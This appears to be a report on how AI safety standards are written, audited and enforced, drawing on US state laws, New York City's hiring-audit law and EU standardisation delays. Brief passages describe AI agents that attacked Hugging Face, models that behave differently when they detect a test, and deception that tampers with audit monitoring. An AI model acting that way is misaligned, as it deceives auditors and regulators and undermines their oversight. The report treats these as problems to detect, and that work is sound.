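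The Hugging Face attack led to another argument about wording. OpenAI's framework calls for safeguards before development continues on a model with "Critical" cyber capabilities. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI and Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project told Fortune (2026) in July that an internal model seemed to have reached that level. Under the framework's 2025 edition, a model can reach it by devising and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a high-level goal. Lawyers could argue about whether Hugging Face's systems were hardened and whether the agents' methods were new.

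### Fast rules and vague promises

The best argument for letting developers write their own frameworks is that they can update them as the science changes. A developer that discovers a dangerous ability can add a test for it within days, while an international committee normally spends 12 weeks voting on whether to start work. Developers also know things that outsiders don't, such as how their models behave before safety training. If the state set the tests now, it might choose bad ones, since many published safety benchmarks with the same label rank models inconsistently. Different frameworks also let regulators compare several approaches before choosing one. Finally, a company has little basis for complaining that a rule is unworkable if it wrote the rule itself.

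The main argument against these laws is that they encourage developers to make vague promises, which are hard to breach. Suppose one developer promises four weeks of outside testing for every model, and another promises outside testing "where appropriate". The first releases six models in a year and cuts the testing short for two of them. In New York it could owe $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for the second. The other developer does no outside testing at all and may owe nothing.

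Other pressures discourage vague frameworks. Customers and employees may prefer a company with firm promises, and New York's requirement to describe things "in detail" gives its attorney general a way to challenge an empty framework. The bans on misleading statements also make it risky to advertise a vague framework as a strict one. It is not yet clear which pressures are stronger, because SB 53 has applied for less than a year. Researchers could find out by scoring framework editions from before and after the law on the same 65 criteria, and by counting the clauses that specify a test, a number or a date.

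Legislators could also require courts to interpret unclear terms in a safety framework against the developer that wrote it, as courts in many countries do in contract disputes. Under this rule, OpenAI would have had to follow the stricter reading of its clause on safeguards. By itself, though, the rule would encourage developers to promise less.

### Common minimum content

If every framework must contain certain commitments, a developer cannot avoid obligations by promising less. The ten topics in the American laws are a start, but a developer can address all of them without committing to anything definite. A stronger minimum would require a framework to specify, for each catastrophic risk, the test, the result that triggers action, the safeguards that must then be in place, the person who decides, and the evidence that the company will publish or give to the regulator.

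The developer could still choose the test and the number. Its clause on cyberattacks might then read:

> If the model breaks into at least 3 of the 10 test networks in Annex A without human help, no agent running on it shall have internet access until an outside laboratory has confirmed that the safeguards in Annex B work.

This keeps most of the speed of a self-written rule, since the company can replace Annex A when better test networks become available. It also makes weak promises easy to spot. If four companies act at 3 networks out of 10 and a fifth waits until 8, the regulator can ask the fifth to explain why. Once there is good evidence about where danger begins, the regulator can set its own minimum.

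New York may be able to do something like this without a new law. The RAISE Act lets an office in the state's Department of Financial Services make rules to implement the Act and consider further reporting and publication requirements. The office could define what "in detail" means, although a developer might challenge a rule that dictated what it must promise, not just what it must describe. A large company would probably write one framework for all three states, so a New York rule could also improve the frameworks that people in California and Illinois see. The office is still small, and made its first full-time hire in September 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). By November it had opened registration, and the state's attorney general had created a separate AI enforcement unit (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates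 AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

Requiring minimum content has the same drawbacks as other fixed pass marks, and publishing exact thresholds and test networks could also help attackers. The American laws allow developers to remove sensitive details from what they publish, but outsiders then cannot check compliance with the clause. The EU's code deals with this by giving the Commission's AI Office the full framework, while the public may see only a summary. New York's office could also require developers to send it the complete text, so that at least one outside body could compare each test result with the promised threshold.

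## Checking compliance and penalising breaches

Even if New York's office receives every complete framework, somebody has to compare the test results with the promised thresholds and penalise developers that fall short. Enforcing a standard takes five steps. The provider keeps evidence, an assessor examines it, an accreditation body checks that the assessor is competent and impartial, a regulator acts on the findings, and a sanction leaves a provider that breaches the standard worse off than complying would have.

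For the health chatbot, the evidence is the transcripts and version records, and the assessor is the laboratory that runs the emergency cases. A breach leads to a penalty only if all four steps before the penalty work. If each step works 80% of the time, independently of the others, about 41% of breaches are penalised.

### Who does the checking

A provider can assess its own product, an independent body can certify it, or the government can test it.

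| | Self-assessment | Certification | Government testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Lowest | Higher, and the provider usually pays | Mostly public, unless the agency charges a fee |
| Independence | None | Depends on who chooses and pays the assessor | Independent of the provider, but open to political pressure |
| Access to the system | Complete | Whatever the contract allows | Whatever the law compels or the provider offers |
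| Example | Internal control under EU product law | An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Chinese officials' tests before a chatbot's launch |

The provider knows most about its system but has the least reason to report bad news. Officials have more reason to report it but know less about the system, particularly if they can only use the product as a customer would.

NTIA's *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024) cites a definition of certification as an independent body's statement that a system has met criteria set in advance. NTIA considers it impractical to require certification of all AI systems, because companies will build AI into so many products. Some respondents to its consultation wanted the government to license the riskiest general-purpose models before release. Others objected that licensing would protect established companies from new competitors. A $500,000 assessment would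 cost 0.005% of a company's $10 billion revenue, but 25% of a start-up's $2 million revenue.

Self-assessment is reasonable where mistakes do little harm and customers can easily notice them. It is less suitable for hiring tools, because a rejected applicant seldom learns how the tool treated other applicants.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) bars employers from using an automated tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice. The city began to enforce the law in July 2023.

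The law is unusual in naming a metric. For each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two, the auditor calculates

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group.

In an example from the city's rules, a tool selects 667 of 1,390 men (48%) and 555 of 1,181 women (47%). The impact ratio for women is 0.47 / 0.48, or about 0.98.

This resembles the "four-fifths rule" in US employment law. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method harms a group disproportionately. It is a rule of thumb and does not settle whether there was illegal discrimination. It is especially unreliable for small groups. In the city's example, the tool selects 18 of 41 Native American applicants, for a ratio of 0.85. Selecting two fewer would have lowered the ratio to 0.75.

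Local Law 144 has no pass mark. In another of the city's examples, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit", and white applicants have an impact ratio of 0.58. The employer could publish that figure and keep using the tool without breaching Local Law 144, although other laws against discrimination would still apply.

### Gaps in the definitions

The law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The city's rules narrow this to three situations: the employer relies only on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. If an employer weights the tool's score at 40%, an interview at 40% and a written test at 20%, the law does not apply, because the score counts no more than the interview. If the employer raised the score's weight to 41% and cut the interview's to 39%, it would need an audit.

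Industry lobbying helped shape this definition and influenced the decision to leave out age, disability and pregnancy, according to *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024), a study of the city's audit system.

The metric can also miss disparities among the applicants an employer selects. For tools that give scores, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median, even if the employer interviews only the top tenth. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is a perfect 1.0. But if the employer interviews the 20 highest scorers, and 15 of them are men, the ratio at that cut-off is 5/15, or 0.33. A regulator could fix this by requiring auditors to use the employer's actual cut-off.

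Missing data can make the reported ratios almost meaningless. Auditors have to report how many applicants are of unknown race or sex, but leave them out of the ratios. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, analysed the 116 bias audits they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, and 83% of them had such applicants.

To show how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated what would happen if everybody with missing data belonged to one group. If *s* of a group's *a* known applicants were selected and *x* applicants have no recorded group, the group's true selection rate lies between

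*s* / (*a* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) / (*a* + *x*).

The city's own example has 250 applicants with missing data. The tool selects 170 of 390 Black applicants, which gives a ratio of 0.84. If all 250 were Black, the ratio could be as low as 0.51 or as high as 1.27, holding the rate for white applicants constant. Under this extreme assumption, 70% of the ratios that Gerchick and colleagues could check might really be below 0.8. When they assumed that applicants with missing data had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, the figure fell to 28%.

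### What employers decide for themselves

Employers decide whether the law applies to them, and outsiders have little chance of checking that decision. For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 students act as job seekers and look for audits on the websites of 391 employers in October and November 2023. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers then checked the results and wrote to the employers, and in total they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Only 11 employers had published both.

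The other employers did not necessarily break the law. They might not use such a tool, might have decided that their tool falls outside the definition, or might be hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders cannot tell compliance from a breach. Of the 26 employers that answered their enquiries, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. The sample came largely from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent the city, but the uncertainty about compliance would be the same in any sample.

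Employers also have a good reason not to publish a ratio below 0.8. It could help a rejected applicant to sue, and a discrimination case can cost far more than the city's fines. Of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues found, only nine were below 0.8. Either the tools were mostly fair by this measure, or employers with worse results did not publish them.

Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of their audits. An audit can contain dozens of ratios and is counted if just one is below 0.8, which helps explain the apparent contradiction. Their collection was also larger and covered another year.

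Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, note that the rules also largely let auditors decide how to get access to a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Auditors normally have to use records of real applicants, but they may use "test data" if there are too few records for a statistically significant result. About 16% of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected relied on test data. In one case the auditor had generated the applicants' scores at random, so the audit could provide no information about the tool. Employers can also share an audit based on pooled data from several companies, so a reader often can't tell how the tool performed at the company that published the audit.

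Some of these problems would be easy to fix. For example, some employers now replace last year's audit with the new one at the same web address. Gerchick and colleagues propose that employers send every audit to the city in a standard format and that the city keep them all in a public archive. An archive would not expose employers that wrongly claim to be exempt. To expose those employers, the law could require every large employer to register the software it uses in hiring and explain any exemption it claims.

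### Complaints that went astray

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has relied mainly on complaints to find breaches. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined its work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). When the Comptroller's staff phoned in test complaints about hiring tools to the city's helpline, 75% of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer, as Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

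The department reviewed 32 companies that had published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, including doubts about auditors' independence and methods. These are only potential breaches, but the difference is too large to be explained by a few borderline cases. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. The 32 companies were the easiest to inspect because they had published their audits.

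The city replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, promising to route complaints properly and to ask employers for demonstrations of their tools. But it declined to study why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding breaches without relying on complaints. A lack of complaints is weak evidence of compliance when applicants seldom know that a tool has assessed them.

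It's unclear how much the law itself limited inspectors. Wright and colleagues wrote that it gives the department no proactive powers of investigation, while Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells bias audits, say it allows proactive enforcement. The law's text mentions neither complaints nor inspections, but the department's commissioner can issue subpoenas, as WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) explains. The law firm reported in November that the department had more money, more staff and a new research division, and it advised companies to list their automated hiring tools. More inspectors should help with the misdirected calls and superficial reviews, but they can't fix the gaps in the definitions.

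### Auditing the leading AI developers

Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first US state law to require this. How much these audits reveal will depend on their depth. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" for describing that depth. Brundage works at AVERI, an organisation that promotes independent auditing of AI.

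| Level | Time and access | What auditors could detect | What they could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Limited | Usually a few weeks, with access to several versions of one system | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Undisclosed systems and deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2: Moderate | Months, with internal records and staff interviews | Selective reporting, and gaps between policy and practice | Problems in areas they did not sample | $1 million or more |
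| 3: High | Several years, with full access to models and continuous monitoring | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Deception that tampers with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4: Very high | Continuous, with several teams, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Even fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

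Brundage and colleagues describe the costs as loose estimates with very high uncertainty. They recommend level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026, they thought level 3 might be possible by early 2027 and level 4 by late 2027, if serious investment began soon.

The main risk at level 1 is that the auditor examines the wrong thing. A developer has many models at once, including experimental ones with fewer safeguards, so an accurate audit of its public chatbot can still miss the greatest danger. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 ran on experimental models, so an auditor who spent three weeks testing OpenAI's public products would have been unlikely to spot that risk. Brundage and colleagues therefore argue for auditing the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions.

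A yearly audit can also go out of date quickly. A developer that releases a model every two months will release six between audits. Brundage and colleagues propose reviewing slow-changing matters such as governance once or twice a year, examining each major release or incident when it happens, and monitoring the system's behaviour automatically in between. Each finding would come with a list of the assumptions it depends on, and would lapse when they stop being true.

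*Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)* (Lupo, Vo and Locke, 2026) goes further, arguing that periodic audits cannot keep up with AI agents. It proposes linking each legal duty to a claim, a control and a stream of automatically collected evidence. If a control failed, the claim that depends on it would fail immediately. This works well for things a computer can check, such as whether a safety filter is switched on, but it would help much less with questions such as whether managers ignored a warning. The framework earned the top grade on a benchmark that Lupo and colleagues designed, so an independent trial would be more informative.

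### Who checks the auditors

Accreditation gives regulators and customers a reason to trust an assessor they don't know. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001. It adds AI-specific rules to those in ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. A national accreditation body, such as UKAS in the United Kingdom, can assess a certifier against both standards.

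The general standard forbids certifiers to sell consultancy on management systems, so they cannot design a company's system and then approve it. It also requires a visit at least once a year during the three years that a certificate normally lasts. ISO/IEC 42006 adds requirements, for example on auditors' knowledge of AI. These rules should exclude incompetent certifiers, but the certificate covers how a company manages AI, not whether its X-ray tool or chatbot works. A laboratory that tests products needs a different accreditation, usually to ISO/IEC 17025.

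No comparable scheme yet covers audits of frontier developers. Brundage and colleagues propose a tiered accreditation programme and an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit companies listed in the United States. The government would approve this body's standards, and the body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Illinois could benefit from such a scheme if it were in place by 2028. Without one, a developer could hire an auditor that nobody has examined.

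### Lenient auditors and products tuned to the test

Local Law 144 excludes auditors who helped build or use the tool, or who have a financial interest in the employer or vendor. But the employer still chooses the auditor, who may hope to be hired again next year. Gerchick and colleagues found that one auditor gave tools a "pass" on various criteria even where demographic data were missing for most applicants. They found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool on anything.

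An experiment in India suggests that changing who chooses and pays auditors can make their reports much more accurate. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, which had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. For about half the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had independent engineers repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate reports. Under the normal system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit, even when the true figures were higher. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants reduced their pollution. Because the experiment combined these changes, it cannot show which mattered most. AI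 audits also involve more judgment than measuring pollution, which makes repeat checks harder.

Central payment would also make it harder for companies to shop for a lenient auditor. If five auditors each have an independent 20% chance of passing a bad system, a company that can try all five and publish only the best result has a 67% chance of a pass. Random assignment removes that option. A weaker remedy is to make companies disclose every audit they commission, including those they cancel.

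A product that behaves well only during tests can deceive even an honest auditor. The US Environmental Protection Agency's notice of violation to Volkswagen in September 2015 described software that recognised an official emissions test from signs such as steering position and speed, then switched on the full pollution controls. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University helped expose the problem by measuring emissions while driving.

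AI models can also behave differently when they detect a test, even if nobody designed them to. An assessor can copy the road test by opening an ordinary customer account and mixing the test cases with everyday messages. Suppose the health chatbot refers 95% of 300 urgent cases in the official test, but only 85% of 300 similar cases sent through the customer account. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance (its 95% confidence interval is roughly 5 to 15 points), so the regulator should demand an explanation. The provider might have supplied a special version for the test, or the model might have recognised the official cases.

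### How large a penalty has to be

A company that weighs only money will comply if the expected penalty exceeds what it gains from a breach. If *G* is the gain, *p* the chance of being penalised and *F* the total loss when that happens, the condition is

*p* × *F* > *G*, or *F* > *G* / *p*.

Local Law 144 sets fines of up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use is a separate violation. Wright and colleagues calculate a theoretical maximum of $547,500 a year. Suppose an employer saves $50,000 a year by skipping the audit. The maximum fine would deter it only if the chance of being penalised were above 9%. If publishing the audit would also expose the employer to lawsuits with an expected cost of $150,000, that chance would have to be above 36%.

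The real chance was probably far lower. Suppose somebody complains about this employer every year. If a quarter of complaints reach the department, and inspectors notice one problem in 17, the chance of detection is about 1.5%. The fine would have to exceed $3.4 million, about six times the legal maximum, to outweigh the $50,000 saving. These rates come from a small number of calls and reviews, so the result is only a rough illustration. If every complaint reached the department and inspectors noticed half the problems, a fine of just over $100,000 would be enough.

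Hiring inspectors can therefore deter breaches as much as raising fines does. An inspector who spends a week on each review can complete about 45 a year. If employers in the city used 1,000 such tools, three inspectors choosing at random could check 13.5% of them annually. If their reviews were accurate, a fine of about $370,000 would deter an employer from skipping a $50,000 audit. An annual fee of $600 per tool would raise $600,000, which might well cover the inspectors' salaries.

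For the largest AI developers, better inspection alone is not enough. Suppose a developer gains $50 million by skipping a promised month of outside tests and releasing its model early. The maximum penalty for a repeat violation in New York or Illinois is $3 million, which would not outweigh that gain even if the developer were certain to be caught. The EU's limit is 3% of turnover, or $600 million for a company with a turnover of $20 billion, which would deter the same breach if the chance of being penalised were above about 8%. An order to withdraw the model could also work, since it would take away the gain. Lost customers and lawsuits also add to *F*, so the state penalties may deter more than the fines alone would.

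Large fines are harder to justify when the test is unreliable, because some will fall on companies that complied. What deters a company is the difference between its chance of a fine if it breaches the standard, *p*_b, and its chance if it complies, *p*_c:

(*p*_b − *p*_c) × *F* > *G*.

Suppose a regulator tests one health chatbot in ten each year and fines every provider that fails, and a provider would save €1 million by selling a bad chatbot instead of a good one. With the 300-case test described earlier, the bad chatbot fails about 95% of the time and the good one about 5%, so the fine has to exceed roughly €11 million to outweigh that saving. With only 100 cases, the bad chatbot fails 79% of the time and the good one 13%, so the fine has to exceed about €15 million. With fines that large, the provider of a good chatbot would lose on average about €54,000 a year to undeserved fines under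 the longer test, and almost €200,000 under the shorter one.

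## Recognising when a standard is out of date

Inspectors and fines can force companies to follow a standard that no longer protects anyone. A standard may be out of date on the day it is published if the committee writing it works slowly. If it is current at publication, it becomes outdated later as AI systems and test methods change.

### How late the European standards are

In May 2023 the Commission requested standards for the AI Act by April 2025. CEN and CENELEC reported significant delays in September 2024. Kroet's *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act* (2025) reports that by April 2025 they expected the work to run into 2026. In June 2025 the *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) replaced the original request and gave the standards bodies ten weeks, until 31 August. They missed that deadline too, according to European Parliament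 Research.

CEN-CENELEC announced the first standard, EN 18286 on quality management, on 30 July 2026, about 15 months after the original deadline. The Official Journal cited it in October.

The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, or a year later for AI built into regulated products. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. In the preamble, the European Union cites the late standards and the slow creation of national authorities as reasons. The delay will have a lasting effect, because a model already on sale when the duties begin can generally stay on sale without meeting them until its design changes significantly.

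The Commission had proposed linking the start of the duties to the readiness of the standards. The Parliament and the Council replaced this with fixed dates, as the law firm A&O Shearman explains in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Companies can plan for fixed dates more easily, but they will have to comply without standards if the committee is late again.

Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026) lists JTC 21 drafts on risk management, logging, transparency, human oversight, datasets, bias, cybersecurity, computer vision and conformity assessment. CEN-CENELEC sent the risk management and logging drafts to public enquiry in May 2026. All these standards were still in development in late October. The Commission also asked for a standard on robustness, but none of the main drafts on the list has that word in its title. Laboratories that test the X-ray tool may therefore have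 to wait especially long for an agreed method. The Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models.

EN 18286 took eleven and a half months from the start of its enquiry to its citation in the Official Journal. At that pace, the standards on risk management and logging would be cited in spring 2027. A draft that enters its enquiry in mid-December 2026 would be cited at the end of November 2027, days before the first duties apply. The Commission's request expires before then, on 28 February 2027, unless the Commission extends it.

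### Where the time went

The table divides up the 41 months between the request and the citation of EN 18286.

| Stage | Period | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|
| Before JTC 21 approved the project | May 2023 to October 2024 | 17 months |
| Drafting | October 2024 to October 2025 | 12 months |
| Public enquiry | October 2025 to January 2026 | 3 months |
| Handling comments and final vote | January to June 2026 | 5 months |
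| Adoption | June to July 2026 | 1 month |
| Commission's review and citation | July to October 2026 | 3 months |

The formal consensus steps (the enquiry, the comments and the vote) took about eight months, and the legal review at the end took three. Consensus also slows drafting, because experts have to settle their disagreements over each clause, but the length of that delay can't be worked out from these dates.

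The longest stage came before the project started, probably in part because the Commission requested the standards a year before the AI Act was final. By contrast, the EU adopted the Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products, in October 2024, and the Commission requested standards for it the following February, in its *Commission Implementing Decision of 3.2.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025). The first standard appeared on 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*.

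The first cybersecurity standard took 21 months from the request and the first AI standard, EN 18286, took 38, but both took about 25 months from the adoption of their respective laws. Immature science therefore does not seem to have delayed EN 18286 much, which makes sense for a standard about how a company manages quality. It is a more plausible cause of delay for the standards on accuracy, robustness and bias, where researchers still disagree about what to measure.

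Drafting is also slow because it relies on volunteers. Employers usually lend the experts who write the drafts, so committee work competes with their ordinary jobs. In September 2025, JTC 21's secretariat told national governments that many of the experts who had joined were new to drafting standards (Council of the EU, *Standards in support of AI Act*, 2025). Adding volunteers does not necessarily speed up a committee, because each one can raise objections and the newcomers need help.

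CEN and CENELEC's efforts to catch up have drawbacks. According to ETUC, on 30 September 2025 they stopped registering new AI projects unrelated to the Commission's request, so newer topics have to wait. Under the October 2025 measures, they can also skip the final vote on a standard if the enquiry goes well. JTC 21 then leaves the comments from the enquiry for the next version, so it may publish a standard with faults that commenters have already pointed out.

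### A test that aged in eight months

ARC-AGI-3 is a reasoning test that places AI models in unfamiliar interactive environments. The ARC Prize Foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) that people could solve all the environments, while leading models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard one, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). EN 18286 took slightly longer than the time between those two sets of results to go from the start of its enquiry to adoption, which was only part of its development.

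Suppose a committee had decided in March that any model scoring at least 20% on ARC-AGI-3 needed an outside review before release. No leading model would have needed one at the time. By November the rule would have applied to GPT-6.2 Astra and to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 79% on the standard set-up (Mowshowitz, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, November 2026). As more models passed 20%, the threshold would no longer help the committee decide which of them to review first.

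A minimum score would have become just as outdated. A 50% minimum would have excluded every leading model in March, but neither of these two eight months later. With a 75% minimum, GPT-6.2 Astra would pass on the adapted set-up and fail on the standard one. A committee can prevent that ambiguity by specifying the set-up, but that set-up may soon differ from how customers use the models.

Other requirements, such as a duty to keep test records, last longer because they do not depend on how well models reason. Capability can also improve much faster than the properties that safety standards are meant to protect, as the Princeton researchers found when they compared AI agents' accuracy with their reliability.

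### Signs that a standard has expired

A committee can look for five signals, but each of them can also have a harmless explanation.

| Signal | How to detect it | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Scores bunched at the ceiling | Compare the past year's scores with their margin of error | The products really are that good |
| Incidents among compliant systems | Match incident reports to a register of certified systems and compare rates | Most systems on the market comply |
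| New types of system outside the scope | Ask laboratories to record products and functions they could not test | Another standard covers them |
| Failed replications | Pay a second team to repeat some tests and validation studies | The repeat study was too small |
| Better methods in the literature | Search every year, and run the old and new tests on the same systems | The new test works only on the systems its makers tried |

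Suppose ten chatbots take the 300-case referral test and all score between 96% and 98%. Each score has a margin of error of about 2 points, so their ranking is mostly luck. If the chatbots do catch nearly every emergency, the test has served its purpose and can still be used to reject a bad new chatbot. But the cases may have leaked or become too easy to recognise. A laboratory can check by testing the chatbots on 300 new cases of similar difficulty. If the scores fall to 85%, the committee needs new cases, though the requirement may still be sound. A weak test can also produce scores near the maximum from the start, as Guldimann and colleagues' benchmark for memorised personal data did.

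Incident counts can mislead when nearly everybody complies. Suppose 90 certified chatbots each cause one serious incident a year, and 10 uncertified ones each cause four. The certified chatbots account for 90 of the 130 incidents, or 69%, even though their rate is a quarter of the others'. The committee should compare rates and watch whether the gap narrows. But a single incident can justify a review if it reveals a kind of failure the test does not cover.

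AI agents are the clearest current example of a new type of system. The referral clause applies only to the first 50 words of a chatbot's reply. If the chatbot's next version can phone for an ambulance, it could pass the test and still send the ambulance to the wrong address. NIST's slide deck *Building Measurement Probes into Agentic AI Ecosystems* describes how the agency is extending existing cybersecurity and other frameworks to agents.

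NIST has also built prototype "measurement probes" for agents that write research reports, which automatically compare each cited claim with its source. One checks whether the source supports the claim, another detects distortions such as turning "suggests" into "proves", and a third checks whether the evidence is strong enough for so broad a claim. A multiple-choice benchmark cannot detect these faults. The probes use a language model as the judge, so they need the same validation as any other automated grader.

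A replication can fail by chance. Suppose a study of ten chatbots finds a correlation of 0.8 between their test scores and doctors' verdicts on real conversations, and two years later a study of ten newer chatbots finds only 0.3. With so few chatbots, the drop could easily be due to chance. With the same correlations but 30 chatbots in each study, chance would be an unlikely explanation.

Companies have to apply the AI Act's requirements in the light of the "generally acknowledged state of the art". In its request for standards, the European Commission defines this as technical capability that rests on consolidated findings and that people in the field accept as good practice, so a newly published method would not qualify. This protects companies from having to adopt every new method, but even a well-maintained standard will lag somewhat behind research as a result.

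### Incident reports, monitoring and scientific panels

Much of the evidence for these signals comes from systems already in use. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) examines how well organisations monitor AI after release. It draws on a review of 87 papers and three workshops held in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies.

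They divide monitoring into six categories:

- functionality: whether the system still works as intended
- operations: whether its infrastructure provides a consistent service
- human factors: how people interact with it
- security: whether it resists attacks and misuse
- compliance: whether it follows laws and standards
- large-scale impacts: whether it benefits people and society

The workshops and the literature covered compliance less than most of the other categories. Participants often did not know what to monitor for compliance, whereas for functionality they mainly wanted better methods. A standards committee would need both kinds of monitoring to find out whether systems that comply also work well.

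Incident reports are hard to turn into reliable rates. Rao and colleagues found no settled definition of an AI incident, no central body to report to, and databases that each use their own criteria. Companies have little incentive to report, and one workshop participant complained that monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. A rise in reported incidents might therefore only mean that journalists are more interested. Some harms, such as a hiring tool's slight bias against older applicants, may produce no reports at all. ISO and IEC are developing ISO/IEC 25870, a standard on the data that incident reports should contain, which could at least make reports easier to compare.

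Monitoring by providers could fill some of these gaps, but providers often lack correct answers to compare a system's outputs with. After a user closes the health chatbot, its provider seldom learns whether the user's chest pain was a heart attack. Pop-up surveys are a poor substitute, because most users ignore them and unhappy users are more likely to answer. Workshop participants also wanted agreed baselines and thresholds, without which nobody can say how large a drop in performance should prompt action.

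NIST AI 800-4 collects expert opinions and published findings, so it cannot show how common each problem is. Its workshops took place in April and May 2025, ten months before publication, and practice may have improved since. One paper it cites warns that "standards produced today are unlikely to be sufficient in a year".

The EU has made monitoring more flexible, but the resulting data will probably be harder to compare. The original AI Act required the Commission to adopt a common template for providers' monitoring plans. The Digital Omnibus replaced this with guidance, including a voluntary template, which the Commission must publish by 2 September 2027. A maker of X-ray tools can now design a plan that suits its product, but a committee combining data from ten makers may find that each has counted different things.

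Scientific panels can help interpret evidence that is incomplete or contradictory. Uuk reports that in November 2026 the Commission's AI Office briefed the AI Act's Advisory Forum on new capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research. The chair and vice-chair of the Act's scientific panel took part in the meeting. Such a briefing could alert a standards committee to new types of system before complaints arrive. But the scientific panel mainly advises on general-purpose models, for which no harmonised standards exist, so it may not notice that a standard on hiring tools is out of date.

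### Standardising too early

A committee that worries about being late can adopt a poor method too soon. Desai and colleagues found evidence that the bias benchmark BBQ seems to measure reasoning more than bias. If legislators had set a pass mark on BBQ when companies began to report it, that evidence would have arrived after the law.

A poor test method can be hard to remove from a standard. Laboratories invest in equipment and training for it, companies design their products around it, and companies whose products have already passed have a reason to oppose a new test. If the standard gives a presumption of conformity, products that passed the poor test are also harder to challenge.

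Waiting costs something too, because people go without whatever protection a good method would have given them. Suppose a good method would prevent *b* injuries a year, while a poor one would cause *h* extra injuries a year by making people trust unsafe products. Let *q* be the chance that the method is poor, *w* the number of years of research needed to find out, and *L* the number of years a poor method would stay in force. Publishing now is better than waiting if

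*w*(1 − *q*)*b* > *L* *q* *h*.

The left side is the expected number of injuries prevented by not waiting, and the right side is the expected number caused before the committee replaces a poor method. If a good method prevents ten injuries a year, a poor one causes five a year, the research takes two years and the chance of a poor method is 30%, the left side is 14 and the right side is 1.5 × *L*, where *L* is the number of years the committee takes to replace a poor method. Publishing now is better if the committee would replace a poor method within about nine years. If the chance of a poor method is 70%, the committee would have to replace it in under two years.

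This calculation can help judge CEN-CENELEC's decision to leave comments for the next version, which they say JTC 21 will begin preparing immediately after publication. If that version takes as long as EN 18286 took to get from request to citation, a poor method would stay in force for almost three and a half years. In this example, that would be acceptable for the method with a 30% chance of being poor, but not for the one with a 70% chance.

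## Procedures for revising a standard

How long a poor test stays in force depends largely on what the committee wrote into the standard at the start. The committee can make some parts easier to change than others, refer to documents that change, set a date or event that forces a review, or give someone the power to change a number in the standard. These methods tend to fail in different ways.

### Separating what lasts from what changes

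Layering means sorting clauses by how soon they are likely to need changing. Lasting duties go in the main text, and tests go somewhere easier to revise. For the health chatbot, the duty to send urgent cases to emergency care would go in the main text, and the test cases and prompts would go elsewhere.

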